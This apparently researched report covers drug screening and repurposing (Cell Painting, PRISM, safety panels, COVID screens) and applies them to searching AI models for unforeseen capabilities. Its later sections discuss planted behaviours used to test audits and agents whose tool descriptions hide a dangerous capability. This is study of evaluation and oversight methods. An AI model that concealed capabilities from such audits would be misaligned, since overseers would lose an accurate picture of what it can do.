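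A compound can also produce a repeatable signal without having the intended effect on cells. For example, if cells are designed to make a glowing protein when the effect occurs, a compound that glows by itself will look like a hit. Researchers use counter-screens to catch such artefacts, such as measuring the compound's glow without any cells. They also run separate tests for general damage to cells.

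Sometimes the best control is a closely related compound. Researchers looking for a way to stop cells from releasing PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, found a weak hit, R-IMPP. It also acted on many other molecules, so they suspected it was merely stressing the cells. But its mirror image, S-IMPP, was just as unselective and had no effect on PCSK9. The effect therefore probably depended on R-IMPP's specific shape, which gave the team a reason to continue.

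### Cell Painting

A microscope can record far more about a cell than most screens have used. Singh (2014) found that 60 to 80% of published image-based screens used only one or two features from each sample. Cell Painting, first described in 2013, instead records many features without anyone deciding beforehand which ones matter. Six dyes stain eight parts of the cell, including its DNA, its internal skeleton and the mitochondria that supply its energy. An automated microscope then photographs the cells in five colour channels, and software measures over a thousand features, such as size, shape, texture and brightness (Seal, Trapotsi and colleagues, *A Decade in a Systematic Review*, 2024).

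These measurements form a profile, a long list of numbers for each compound. One way to find hits is to calculate how far each profile lies from the average profile of untreated cells. If a compound's measurements are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the untreated averages are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the distance is the square root of (*x*₁ − *c*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *c*ₙ)². Researchers first put the measurements on a common scale so that those with large values don't dominate the distance. A compound with an unusually large distance is a hit, whichever measurements it changed.

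Profiles can also show whether two compounds work in the same way. In the glioblastoma study, alisertib and OTSSP167 had similar effects on cell survival across the range of doses but changed the cells' appearance differently. Counting only the surviving cells would have missed this difference. The images can also be reused. Vincent and colleagues report that researchers at the drug company Janssen used images from one screen to predict which compounds would act on two unrelated targets, and raised the hit rate more than 50-fold.

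Cell Painting results still depend on the choice of cells and dyes. Seal and colleagues describe a test of 3,214 compounds in six cell lines. The line that best revealed whether a compound had any effect could be poor at grouping compounds by mechanism. HepG2 cells, which come from a liver tumour, grow in tight clumps that make changes hard to see. *High-throughput screening identifies the activity of histone deacetylase inhibitors in patient-derived models* used a simpler screen to test 1,448 compounds, many of them approved drugs, in four sarcoma cell lines. It found 324 hits in at least one line but only 51 in all four.

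### Finding the mechanism of daclatasvir

Daclatasvir, a drug for hepatitis C, shows how researchers can find a useful compound first and its target afterwards. The researchers screened compounds on cells that contained a replicon, a stretch of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside the cell. They looked for any compound that stopped the copying, whichever viral or human molecule it acted on.

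The researchers looked for drug-resistant replicons to find the target of the compounds that worked. When a replicon copies itself in the presence of a drug, copies with a protective mutation survive and multiply, and sequencing them shows where the mutation is. Swinney and Lee report that the researchers used these mutations to identify the target as NS5A, a viral protein whose biochemical activity was unknown. A target-based project would have had little reason to choose this protein and no obvious activity to measure. Drugs that act on NS5A are now a key part of the combinations that clear the virus in more than 90% of patients.

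Daclatasvir works in cells at concentrations below one billionth of a mole per litre, and it can work with fewer than one drug molecule for every thousand molecules of its target, NS5A. Vincent and colleagues point out that identifying the target explains neither fact.

Resistance is especially useful with viruses and bacteria because they mutate quickly. With human cells, researchers can see which proteins bind to the compound, or switch off genes one by one to see which change the cells' response. They can also compare the compound's Cell Painting profile with those of familiar drugs. That comparison is less useful when the compound works by a new mechanism, because its profile may not match any of them.

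Knowing a drug's target can even be misleading. The compounds developed from R-IMPP act on the ribosome, the machinery that makes all of a cell's proteins. Normally that would be a good reason to abandon them as too dangerous, but further experiments showed that they blocked the production of PCSK9 more selectively than expected.

Regulators do not require developers to know a drug's target. The United States first approved lenalidomide, a drug for several blood cancers, in 2005, and researchers worked out its mechanism only in 2014. Seal and colleagues estimate that about 7 to 18% of drugs approved in the United States have no defined target. But without a target, researchers find it harder to anticipate side effects and need another way to tell whether the drug is working in patients.

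### The dispute over yield

A count by Swinney and Anthony (2011) revived phenotypic screening. They examined drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 50 were first-in-class small molecules, meaning relatively small chemical compounds that worked in a way no earlier drug had. As Seal and colleagues recount, phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based work 17, while the other five were synthetic versions of natural substances. The result was surprising because the industry had concentrated on targets during this period. Among drugs that followed an existing one, target-based work produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30.

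Eder and colleagues (2014) extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They credited target-based work with 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs and phenotypic screening with eight.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs counted | 50 small molecules | 113 small molecules and biologics |
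| Target-based | 17 | 78 (45 small molecules, 33 biologics) |
| Phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Other drugs found without a target hypothesis | Not a separate category | 25 |

Some of the difference comes from biologics, drugs such as antibodies that manufacturers usually make in living cells. Eder and colleagues included 33 of these in the target-based total. Without them, target-based drugs still outnumber phenotypic ones by 45 to 33, even if every drug found without a target hypothesis counts as phenotypic.

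The longer period probably explains much of this remaining lead. The techniques for target-based work arrived around 1985, and the median target-based drug in the later count took 20 years from the first publication of its underlying idea to approval. A drug whose idea was first published in 1990 would typically have been approved in 2010, too late for the first count. Subtracting the first count from the second suggests that 28 target-based small molecules and only five others were approved between 2009 and 2013, though this estimate is rough because the two teams classified some drugs differently.

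The figure of eight depends on a narrow definition. Eder and colleagues counted a drug as coming from phenotypic screening only if researchers had tested a large number of compounds, usually chosen at random, without a target in mind. Another 25 drugs came from work on compounds whose effects were already partly known. Swinney and Lee, one of whom co-wrote the 2011 count, object that phenotypic discovery can be much more than random screening. Their objection is reasonable if the question is whether drug discovery needs a target, but eight drugs in 15 years is the more relevant figure for someone deciding whether to screen a large library of unfamiliar compounds.

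Neither count gives a success rate, because neither includes the projects that failed. All but four of the drugs that Eder and colleagues classed as found without a target hypothesis originated before about 1985, when researchers had few alternatives. The early lead of these drugs may therefore reflect how companies worked in the 1970s more than which method works better. More recent totals may be hard to compare with either count, because Okuyama found a shift from small molecules towards antibodies and drugs made of genetic material (*Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, 2023).

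### How closely the test resembles the disease

The FDA approved risdiplam in 2020, too late for it to be included in either count. It treats spinal muscular atrophy, whose type 1 form kills 95% of affected children by 18 months. These children lack a working SMN1 gene. People also have a nearly identical gene, SMN2, but when cells process its instructions they usually leave out a section called exon 7, and the resulting protein is unstable. Two research groups screened for compounds that made cells keep exon 7. According to Swinney and Lee, the groups used simple engineered cells that signalled when this happened.

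Those cells did not resemble a child's nerves and muscles, but the assay measured the step that a drug needed to correct. Risdiplam shifted SMN2 processing in the intended direction in healthy volunteers, and a later trial found a medical benefit for patients. Vincent and colleagues call this kind of connection a "chain of translatability", in which the same molecular mechanism links the first assay, any later disease models and the disease in people.

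Using a whole animal does not guarantee such a connection. The experimental cancer drug DMXAA looked promising in preclinical tests but failed in clinical trials. Researchers later found that it activated the mouse version of a protein called STING but not the human version. Tests for drugs against infections have an advantage because killing the organism in a dish is close to what the drug has to do in the patient.

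Vincent and colleagues conclude that a screen's success depends heavily on how closely the test system resembles the disease in the ways that matter for treatment. They cite Scannell and Bosley, who found that a small improvement in how well a test system predicts results in patients can outweigh a tenfold or greater difference in the number of compounds tested. Researchers usually cannot confirm how good a test system is until late in a project, when they can compare its predictions with patients' results.

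## How are new uses and hidden hazards found in existing drugs?

In most drug discovery, researchers pick a disease and test compounds until one helps. In repurposing, they start with an existing drug and test it for other uses. A developer trying to find out what else a finished AI model can do is in much the same position. Drug researchers have searched by mass screening, by inference from similar drugs and, for hazards, with standard panels of safety tests. But people discovered most of the famous new uses by accident.

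### Accidents in patients

Pfizer tested sildenafil against heart disease and high blood pressure. It never sold the drug for either purpose, but men in the trials reported erections, and Pfizer marketed it as Viagra. Pizzorno, Padey and colleagues (2019), in *Drug Repurposing Approaches for the Treatment of Influenza Viral Infection*, add that sildenafil was later used to treat high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Both uses depend on the enzyme that Pfizer had meant the drug to block, but this enzyme is active in several parts of the body, and the drug had its effect where Pfizer had not expected it.

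Thalidomide went on sale in the 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before manufacturers withdrew it. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who could not sleep and noticed that the man's painful skin sores cleared up. Researchers later found that thalidomide also works against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and developed the related drug lenalidomide. Vincent and colleagues explain that lenalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, and changes which proteins it marks. Thalidomide probably causes birth defects through cereblon too, so the hazard and the medical use are linked.

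Vincent and colleagues list two more accidental discoveries of this kind. Minoxidil, a blood-pressure drug, made patients grow hair, and amantadine, a flu drug, was found to ease Parkinson's disease. By contrast, they wrote in 2022, planned screens of existing drugs had not led to any approved new use. Patients have an advantage over a screen because the drug has to work in their bodies, they take it at a dose people can tolerate, and they can report effects that nobody thought to measure.

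### Testing 4,518 drugs on 578 cancers

Corsello, Nagari and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering the anti-cancer potential of non-oncology drugs by systematic viability profiling*, tried to find new uses for drugs systematically rather than by accident. They tested 4,518 drugs, 77% of them unrelated to cancer, on 578 human cancer cell lines. Testing every combination separately, three times each, would have taken nearly eight million wells, so they used a method called PRISM, in which each cell line carries its own short DNA sequence as a barcode. They mixed 25 lines in one well, added a drug and waited five days. They then measured how much of each barcode remained, which showed how well each line had survived.

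The first pass used a single dose, 2.5 micromolar (millionths of a mole per litre). The researchers chose 1,448 drugs for retesting at eight doses, from less than 0.001 to 10 micromolar. Just over half of these, 774, were non-cancer drugs.

Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, including bleach, so the researchers looked for drugs that killed some lines and spared others. They measured this with the bimodality coefficient:

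b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here *n* is the number of cell lines, *g* measures how lopsided the results are, and *k* measures how heavy their tails are compared with a bell curve. With hundreds of lines, a bell curve scores about 0.33. A drug that killed some lines completely and did nothing to the rest would score 1. The researchers also checked whether an algorithm could predict which lines a drug would kill from features such as gene activity. If it could, doctors might be able to tell which patients to treat.

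Of the nearly 3,500 drugs screened, 49 non-cancer drugs scored above 0.4 on the first measure and had a correlation above 0.2 between predicted and actual killing. Both thresholds are lenient. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and lowering the first threshold to 0.35 raises the count to 103. The screen therefore found between a few dozen and a hundred drugs worth a closer look.

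Most of the non-cancer drugs that killed cancer cells seem to do so through something other than their intended target. The researchers compared each drug's effects with the effects of disabling the gene for its target. The patterns matched for 15% of active cancer drugs but only 0.8% of active non-cancer drugs. For example, tepoxalin, an arthritis drug for dogs, worked best on cells with a lot of ABCB1, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells and usually makes cancers harder to treat. More than 100 other drugs that block the same enzymes as tepoxalin had no such effect. Disabling ABCB1 made the cells resistant to tepoxalin, but the researchers could not work out exactly how the drug killed them.

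Corsello and colleagues expected that most of their findings would not be ready for testing in patients. Disulfiram, a treatment for alcohol dependence, killed cells that had low levels of certain metal-binding proteins. Many breast and ovarian tumours have lost a stretch of DNA that includes genes for these proteins, so the finding could matter to a lot of patients. But nobody knew whether a tolerable dose would produce a high enough concentration in a tumour, and a drug's safety record covers only the doses that people have taken.

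### Fifteen screens for one virus

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many laboratories screened existing drugs against the same virus, so their results can be used to check how well such screens agree. *Lessons Learned From Limited Overlap of 15 In Vitro COVID-19 Drug Repurposing Screens* (Tomezsko, Phillipson and Walsh, 2023) compared the top hits from 15 of these screens. Of the 304 hits, only 30 appeared in two or more screens, and none appeared in five.

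Some of the disagreement arose because laboratories screened different drug collections. But two laboratories that screened the same collection of about 12,000 compounds had only two top hits in common, out of 25 for one and 20 for the other. They used different cells, added the drugs at different times and set different thresholds. Even for remdesivir, an antiviral that most of the laboratories used for comparison, the concentration needed for half the full effect varied about 70-fold between screens in the same type of cell.

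Many of the 274 hits that appeared in only one screen may be false positives. Others may be real effects that occur only under particular conditions, such as when cells receive the drug hours before the virus. Tomezsko and colleagues could not always tell which, because some laboratories published only their hits, so a drug missing from a list might have failed the test or never been tested.

### Inference from similarity

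Researchers can also predict what a drug might do from its resemblance to others. The Connectivity Map, a database at the Broad Institute, holds more than 1.5 million profiles of how drugs change gene activity in cells, according to Scientific American. A researcher enters the genes that a disease makes more active and those it makes less active, and software looks for drugs that do the opposite. While using the database, Corsello noticed that many approved drugs were missing, which led to the collection that PRISM later drew on. The method's main weakness is that some changes in gene activity are consequences of a disease or part of the body's defence against it. A drug that reverses them may not help the patient, and may even do harm.

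Researchers can also compare drugs by their side effects. If two chemically different drugs cause the same unusual set of side effects, they may act on the same protein. In *Drug Target Identification Using Side-Effect Similarity*, Campillos and colleagues (2008) tested 20 unexpected pairs of drugs found this way in the laboratory and confirmed 13 of the shared targets they had predicted.

Software can calculate how similar two molecules are by listing the small structural features of each, then dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, then 60 different features appear in total and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. *Predicting new molecular targets for known drugs* (Keiser et al., 2009) compared 3,665 drugs with the molecules known to bind to hundreds of proteins. The researchers predicted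 that a drug would bind to a protein if it resembled the molecules that bind to that protein much more than chance would explain. They tested 30 of their thousands of predictions and confirmed 23. One confirmed prediction was that the antidepressant Prozac blocks a receptor in the heart that beta blockers also act on.

The 77% success rate probably doesn't apply to the untested predictions, because the researchers chose which ones to test. A prediction also counted as confirmed if the drug merely acted on the protein in a laboratory. Only five of the 23 effects were strong, and a weak effect may not matter at the doses patients take.

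Newer systems combine many kinds of similarity. At a meeting in August 2026, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described one built by Every Cure, a Philadelphia nonprofit. The system starts from a database of relationships between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, according to the meeting transcript, Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing* (2026). Machine learning then places each drug and disease on a mathematical map, and a drug close to a disease gets a high score. The official stressed that a high score "just tells us where to look".

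### Safety panels

Drug companies search for hazards with safety panels, which are fixed sets of assays for proteins linked to known harms. *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes et al., 2012) draws on the experience of four large companies and recommends testing every candidate drug against at least 44 proteins. A laboratory typically starts with one high concentration, often 10 micromolar. If the drug has a substantial effect on a protein, it tests lower doses to find the concentration that produces half the full effect. It then calculates a safety margin by dividing that concentration by the one expected in patients' blood, counting only the drug that is free to act. A drug that half-blocks a protein at 3 micromolar and reaches 0.05 micromolar in the blood has a safety margin of 60.

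One of the most important assays is for hERG, a channel that helps heart cells reset between beats. Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, blocks this channel. In most people the liver breaks down nearly all of the drug before it reaches the heart. But some common antifungals and antibiotics prevent this, and patients who took them with terfenadine could develop a fatal heart rhythm. Manufacturers stopped selling terfenadine in the United States in the late 1990s. A modern panel would show that the drug blocks hERG, but its safety margin would look adequate to anyone who considered only patients taking it alone.

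When the appetite suppressant fenfluramine went on sale in the United States in 1973, no panel of receptor tests could have caught the damage it caused to heart valves, because scientists did not identify the human form of the receptor involved until the 1990s. In 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic described 24 women who had developed unusual valve damage while taking fenfluramine with another diet drug, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that year. Rothman and colleagues (2000) traced the damage to 5-HT2B, a serotonin receptor found on heart valves.

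Adding 5-HT2B to the panel might not have been enough, because a laboratory that tested only fenfluramine could have missed most of the danger. Fenfluramine has only a weak effect on the receptor, but the body converts it into norfenfluramine, which activates the receptor strongly. The test would also need to distinguish drugs that activate the receptor from those that block it, since blocking it does not cause heart valve damage. The panel that Bowes and colleagues recommended includes 5-HT2B. Regulators have since approved fenfluramine for severe childhood epilepsies, with regular heart scans.

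Panels can therefore catch a new drug that causes harm in a familiar way, and they are quick enough to use on every candidate. But like targeted evaluations of AI models, they test only for hazards that somebody has already identified. People often identify a hazard only after a drug has harmed patients, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs on the market.

Off-target effects can also be useful. The leukaemia drug imatinib also blocks a protein called KIT. According to Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research charity, scientists discovered that mutations in KIT drive certain tumours of the digestive tract. They predicted that imatinib would work against these tumours, and trials confirmed it. Edwards says this kind of repurposing, which starts from a known mechanism rather than an accident or a blind screen, is increasingly common in cancer medicine.

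### The record of planned searches

Vincent and colleagues based their remark about planned screens on Edwards's work. Edwards and a group of more than 50 people, including supporters of such screens, tried to name a drug that had gained approval for a new use because of a laboratory screen with no prior hypothesis. They could not, despite about 20 years of work at dozens of centres. The exercise was informal, so they may have overlooked a case, but so many specialists were unlikely to have missed a major success.

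Edwards traces much of the enthusiasm for these screens to one early result. In the early 2000s, a consortium sent about 1,000 approved drugs to many laboratories without telling them which was which. Minocycline, an antibiotic, did well in several tests related to ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. But when doctors tried it in ALS patients, it made them worse.

Researchers in Japan later used a more realistic test, trying more than 1,000 approved medicines on nerve cells grown from ALS patients' own cells. This identified the Parkinson's drug ropinirole as a candidate, according to ALS News Today's *Therapy Approved for Parkinson’s Has Potential to Treat ALS, Preclinical Study Suggests*. *Phase 1/2a clinical trial in ALS with ropinirole* (2023) then tested it in 20 people. For the first 24 weeks, when neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug, scores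 on the main scale of daily function fell about as much with ropinirole as with placebo. The ropinirole group did better in a later phase, but by then everyone knew what they were taking, and the trial was very small.

The arthritis drug baricitinib may be the best example of a new use found through a planned search. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used a database of biomedical relationships to look for approved drugs that might keep the COVID-19 virus out of cells. They focused on the protein AAK1, found six approved drugs that strongly blocked it, and chose baricitinib partly because the cancer drugs among them had serious side effects. The FDA authorised baricitinib for emergency use against COVID-19 that November and fully approved it for certain hospital patients in 2022.

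Edwards's published paper had said that no approval came first from a "virtual or lab-based screen of old drugs", and baricitinib is a plausible exception to the "virtual" part. It was not found by a blind screen, because the researchers started with a theory about how the virus enters cells. That theory may not explain why the drug worked, since baricitinib probably helps mainly by calming the immune system, as it does in arthritis. Doctors were already trying other drugs that do this.

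A laboratory screen seems to have saved lives in one very rare disease. *Balamuthia*, an amoeba that infects the brain, kills more than 95% of the patients it infects. In 2018 researchers who had tested 2,177 drugs reported that nitroxoline, an antibiotic long used in Europe, killed the amoeba. Slides from the August meeting, published by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), describe two dying patients, one of them a child, who recovered after doctors got emergency permission to use it. If each had a 5% chance of surviving without the drug, the chance that both would survive is 0.25%. This calculation overstates the evidence, because doctors are more likely to publicise recoveries than deaths. Still, a test in a dish is more realistic for an infection than for most other diseases.

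Nitroxoline would not count as a success by Edwards's standard, since it has no approval for this use. It is also ineligible for the FDA's new repurposing programme, which covers only drugs that the agency has already approved for some use. Approval is a demanding standard for old drugs, and useful ones can fall short of it because nobody will pay for a trial. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes a patient with Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, who went into remission on the arthritis drug adalimumab. His doctor estimated that a trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, though fewer than 100 patients a year would probably need the drug for Castleman disease.

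Edwards's claim about blind laboratory screens therefore still appears to hold in late 2026. The repurposing successes the FDA listed at the August meeting were mostly older drugs whose labels it had updated to reflect existing evidence. The newest is leucovorin, a form of folate, for a rare genetic condition that keeps folate out of the brain. Serebrov (2025), in *New FDA fast track for repurposed drugs?*, reports that the agency broke with its usual practice by relying on observational studies. Doctors were already using leucovorin for this condition because they understood the cause, so no screen was needed to find this use.

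Every Cure is trying to search much more widely. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says its software can score all 75 million pairs of drugs and diseases in less than a day. Its medical team reviews a little over 1,000 pairs a month, and at 1,000 a month, reviewing them all would take 6,250 years. The team had assessed about 8,000 pairs when the report appeared, and nine, including one for leucovorin, had become active programmes. Those nine do not show how well the software works, because some of the organisation's ideas come from doctors and patients.

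Better evidence should come from trials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Every Cure will use federal funding to run laboratory studies of at least 20 drugs and clinical trials of another 10 over three years. Cures Within Reach (2026), another nonprofit, has chosen six trials to test AI predictions. Camps, Künzel and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges in drug repurposing*, caution that many promising computer predictions have already failed in patients. If the new trials go well, they will show that high scores are worth following up, but not how many of the millions of unreviewed drug-disease pairs would yield useful treatments.

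## How could a developer screen a model for unknown capabilities?

Few published safety tests of AI models are open-ended searches. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test predefined risks in predefined ways. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

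A developer who wants to search more widely can borrow from drug repurposing, because most parts of a drug screen have a rough counterpart.

| In a drug screen | In a search of a model |
|---|---|
| Drug | One version of the model, with its settings and tools |
| Disease systems, such as cells, tissues and animals | Task domains, such as law, music or puzzles |
| Readout | A scoring program, or another model acting as judge |
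| Dose | Elicitation effort: prompts, attempts, tools, computing time and further training |
| Positive control | A model known to have the ability |
| Negative control | A model known to lack it |
| Profile of many cell measurements | Record of passes and failures on many tasks |
| Counter-screen for artefacts | Check that a success did not come from a leaked answer, a tool or a lenient judge |
| Retest with a fresh sample | New tasks of the same kind, in new wordings |
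| Safety panel | A fixed battery of tests for known hazards, run on every version |

Controls are harder to find for models than for drugs. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, so a safe negative control is a small, old model that has failed despite a lot of effort to draw the ability out. For a positive control, a developer can train the ability into a model on purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) uses planted behaviours to test searches. Its investigating model makes 16 attempts at each target model with each set of tools, and the score depends on how often it identifies the planted behaviour. A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well a search would find unintended abilities.

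### Where the comparison fails

Developers replace or retrain their models every few months, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. But a developer can run thousands of exact copies of a model at once and reset them afterwards, which isn't possible with patients.

Only money and patience limit how much effort someone can put into eliciting a capability, whereas toxicity limits how much of a drug a person can take. Users also change the model, for example by connecting it to new tools. *ACaM* (2026) describes "capability laundering", in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has a dangerous capability that none of its tools' descriptions mentions. To find it, a tester has to analyze what the code does, not just read the descriptions.

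Some users of AI models look for harm on purpose, which limits what anyone can infer from ordinary use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for stopping tests once the next session is unlikely enough to reveal a new kind of failure. The rule assumes that the test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Its guarantee would not cover someone who spends a week hunting for one harmful result, because their sessions are not a random sample of ordinary use.

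The set of possible tasks also has no natural boundary. A list of possible drug targets is finite because the human body has roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, but arithmetic could count as one capability or a thousand, depending on how finely somebody divides it. A developer can therefore count the capabilities a search finds, but has no agreed total to compare that number with.

### Automated Capability Discovery

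Lu and colleagues built one of the best-documented open-ended searches, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD). One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for the model under test, the "subject". In the main experiment GPT-4o played both parts. The search repeats five steps:

1. The software keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!"
2. The scientist sees one earlier task in full and summaries of some others, then writes a new "task family" as a short computer program. The program contains two tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. The scientist can revise it up to five times after seeing any errors and how the subject did.
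3. The software finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If not, the software discards it.
4. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step, and passes if at least 60% succeed.
5. A program scores tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The result goes into the archive, where it can influence later proposals.

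Over 5,000 rounds, the search produced 1,330 new task families, which software sorted into 25 clusters ranging from logic puzzles and computer code to recipes and contracts. The experiment cost $450, or about 10 cents per proposal and 34 cents per family kept. At the end, about one proposal in five still passed the novelty filter, so the search had not run out of new tasks. That rate depends on what GPT-4o classified as new, and a stricter filter would have made the search look more complete.

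People who had used chatbots before checked the results and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that people also passed) with recall (the share of people's passes that the judge also passed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a judge with 82% precision and 90% recall would score 0.86. When the automatic judge's ratings differed from people's, they were more often too generous than too strict.

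Agreement between the automatic judge and human raters was worse on tasks that people rated very difficult. The pass rate from human raters fell steeply as tasks got harder, but the judge's barely changed. This is a serious weakness, because an unexpected capability is most likely to appear on a task that looks too hard for the model. The human ratings on these tasks are not very reliable either, since raters had at most two minutes per task.

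The pass mark also hides rare successes. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least three times in five independent attempts. ACD is better at mapping what a model does reliably than at finding what it can do occasionally. The experiments also used single prompts and replies of at most 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, so they could not have revealed an ability to do tasks that take hours.

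### How surprising were the findings?

Across all clusters, GPT-4o passed about 1,190 of the 1,330 families, or 89%. Nobody counted how many of these successes were unexpected. Lu and colleagues asked the human raters which results surprised them, but the raters marked about 37% of results, successes and failures combined, which was too many to be a useful filter. The researchers also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often didn't match their own. In the end they picked the highlights by hand.

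The paper presents five successes from the main experiment: a riddle about gravity, a three-by-three magic square, the rules of a card game, a description of a solid object, and a logic puzzle about five houses. Many people would have expected a chatbot to manage the first three in 2024.

GPT-4o may have memorized the answer to the more impressive-looking logic puzzle. The paper describes the puzzle as a new variant with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. But the version in the appendix has 15 clues, and they match the famous "zebra puzzle" published in Life International in 1962 almost word for word.

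GPT-4o's description of the solid object is wrong. It describes a plain pyramid and gives its height as both 3 and 5. No object could match the two views, because the front view is 7 units high (a square with sides of 4 units, topped by a triangle 3 units high) and the side view is only 5. None of the five is a convincing example of a capability that nobody expected.

Some other highlights may be clerical errors. They come from a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was the scientist and GPT-4o was the subject. One prompt asks about the invented language Lojban, but the answer is about another, Ithkuil. Another prompt describes a species called Resonants, but the answer is about Chromavores. Each family contains two tasks, so the paper probably prints the instructions for one with the answer to the other.

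The same mix-up could explain a highlighted failure, in which the prompt asks for a cipher made of colour words and GPT-4o uses animals instead, but encodes the message correctly. A drug laboratory would probably have caught such a mix-up by retesting the hit.

ACD is still a cheap way to produce a broad inventory of what a model can do, and using a different model as scientist makes the inventory broader. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist, the search found 2,873 new families in 46 clusters, many about subjects such as quantum-inspired biology or alien languages. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as scientist, by contrast, covered much the same areas as each other. Lu and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of a model, but it also suggests that repeated searches with the same scientist will tend to miss the same things.

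### A video model on tasks it was not trained for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of unintended capabilities by choosing the tasks themselves. They tested Veo 3, a Google model that makes videos from text and images. They gave it a starting picture and an instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video carried out the task. In one test, the picture showed a maze, and the video had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

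The researchers first tested the model on 62 tasks, generating 12 videos for each and judging them by eye. They took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate close to 100% as a sign that it was reliable. They then measured seven tasks more carefully, usually with up to ten attempts per problem. The study used 18,384 videos in total.

Veo 3 solved 78% of the five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about six months earlier. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 also traced the edges of objects, scoring 0.77 against 0.90 for the best specialised system. According to the researchers, developers explicitly train video models for only one of the basic perception tasks, removing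 visual noise.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, scores with the best and worst wordings differed by 40 percentage points on familiar shapes and 64 on random ones. The model also separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because it had seen many green screens in training. A score of zero in the first part of the study is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. Even with a good prompt, the model needs a true success rate of about 22% on a task to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts.

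Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their figures are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt might raise them. This is true only if the scoring is sound. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) tested a later version, Veo 3.1, on other reasoning tasks. The last frame was correct in 66% of cases, but the score fell below 30% when the researchers judged the whole video. Veo 3's maze result is more reliable than most, because software checked the whole path.

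Another possible artefact came from Google's interface, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the video model receives them. The researchers think the Sudoku solutions probably came from this language model. They therefore gave some of the main tasks, including the mazes, to Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own, and it could not reliably solve them from the picture. This kind of test is a good counter-screen for any system with several parts.

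The study had an advantage over ACD because decades of computer vision research had supplied clear tasks and ways to score them. Since it used known tasks, it was closer to a set of targeted evaluations than to an open-ended search.

### Choosing the next test

A broad search runs many tests whose results are easy to guess. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) tried to avoid this in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* with active learning, which uses the results so far to choose the next test. A scientist model divided mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. Software placed each capability on a map, with similar ones close together. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then predicted the scores on untested capabilities and estimated how uncertain each prediction was.

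The uncertainty grows with distance from the capabilities already tested. In the simplest case, with one exact result at distance *d*, the share of the original variance that remains is

1 − exp(−*d*²/*l*²)

where *l* sets how far one result is informative about its neighbours. At half of *l*, 22% of the variance remains, and at twice *l*, 98% does. The software can test the most uncertain capability next, or the one whose result would most reduce the average uncertainty across the map. On OpenAI's o3-mini, both rules improved the predictions at a similar rate, but the second reduced the uncertainty faster.

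This saves effort if related capabilities have similar scores, but that assumption may fail for a latent capability. "Playing chess by continuing a game record" and "playing chess in conversation" would be very close together on such a map, yet OpenAI's models were good at one and bad at the other. The formula also uses distances but no scores, so a surprising result does not by itself lead to more tests nearby. Afkanpour and colleagues mention a rule better suited to finding strengths, which picks the capability with the highest sum of predicted score and a bonus for uncertainty.

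They also checked 180 of the tasks by hand. The automatic verification had accepted only one bad solution but rejected 14 good ones. Rejecting good solutions is tolerable here because it wastes tasks without inflating the model's score. A larger limitation is that the list of 78 capabilities was fixed before testing began.

Other search methods reward new behaviour. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) explains that a search guided only by rising scores can get stuck, and that rewarding new behaviour may help it continue. ACD's novelty filter is a simple version of this idea.

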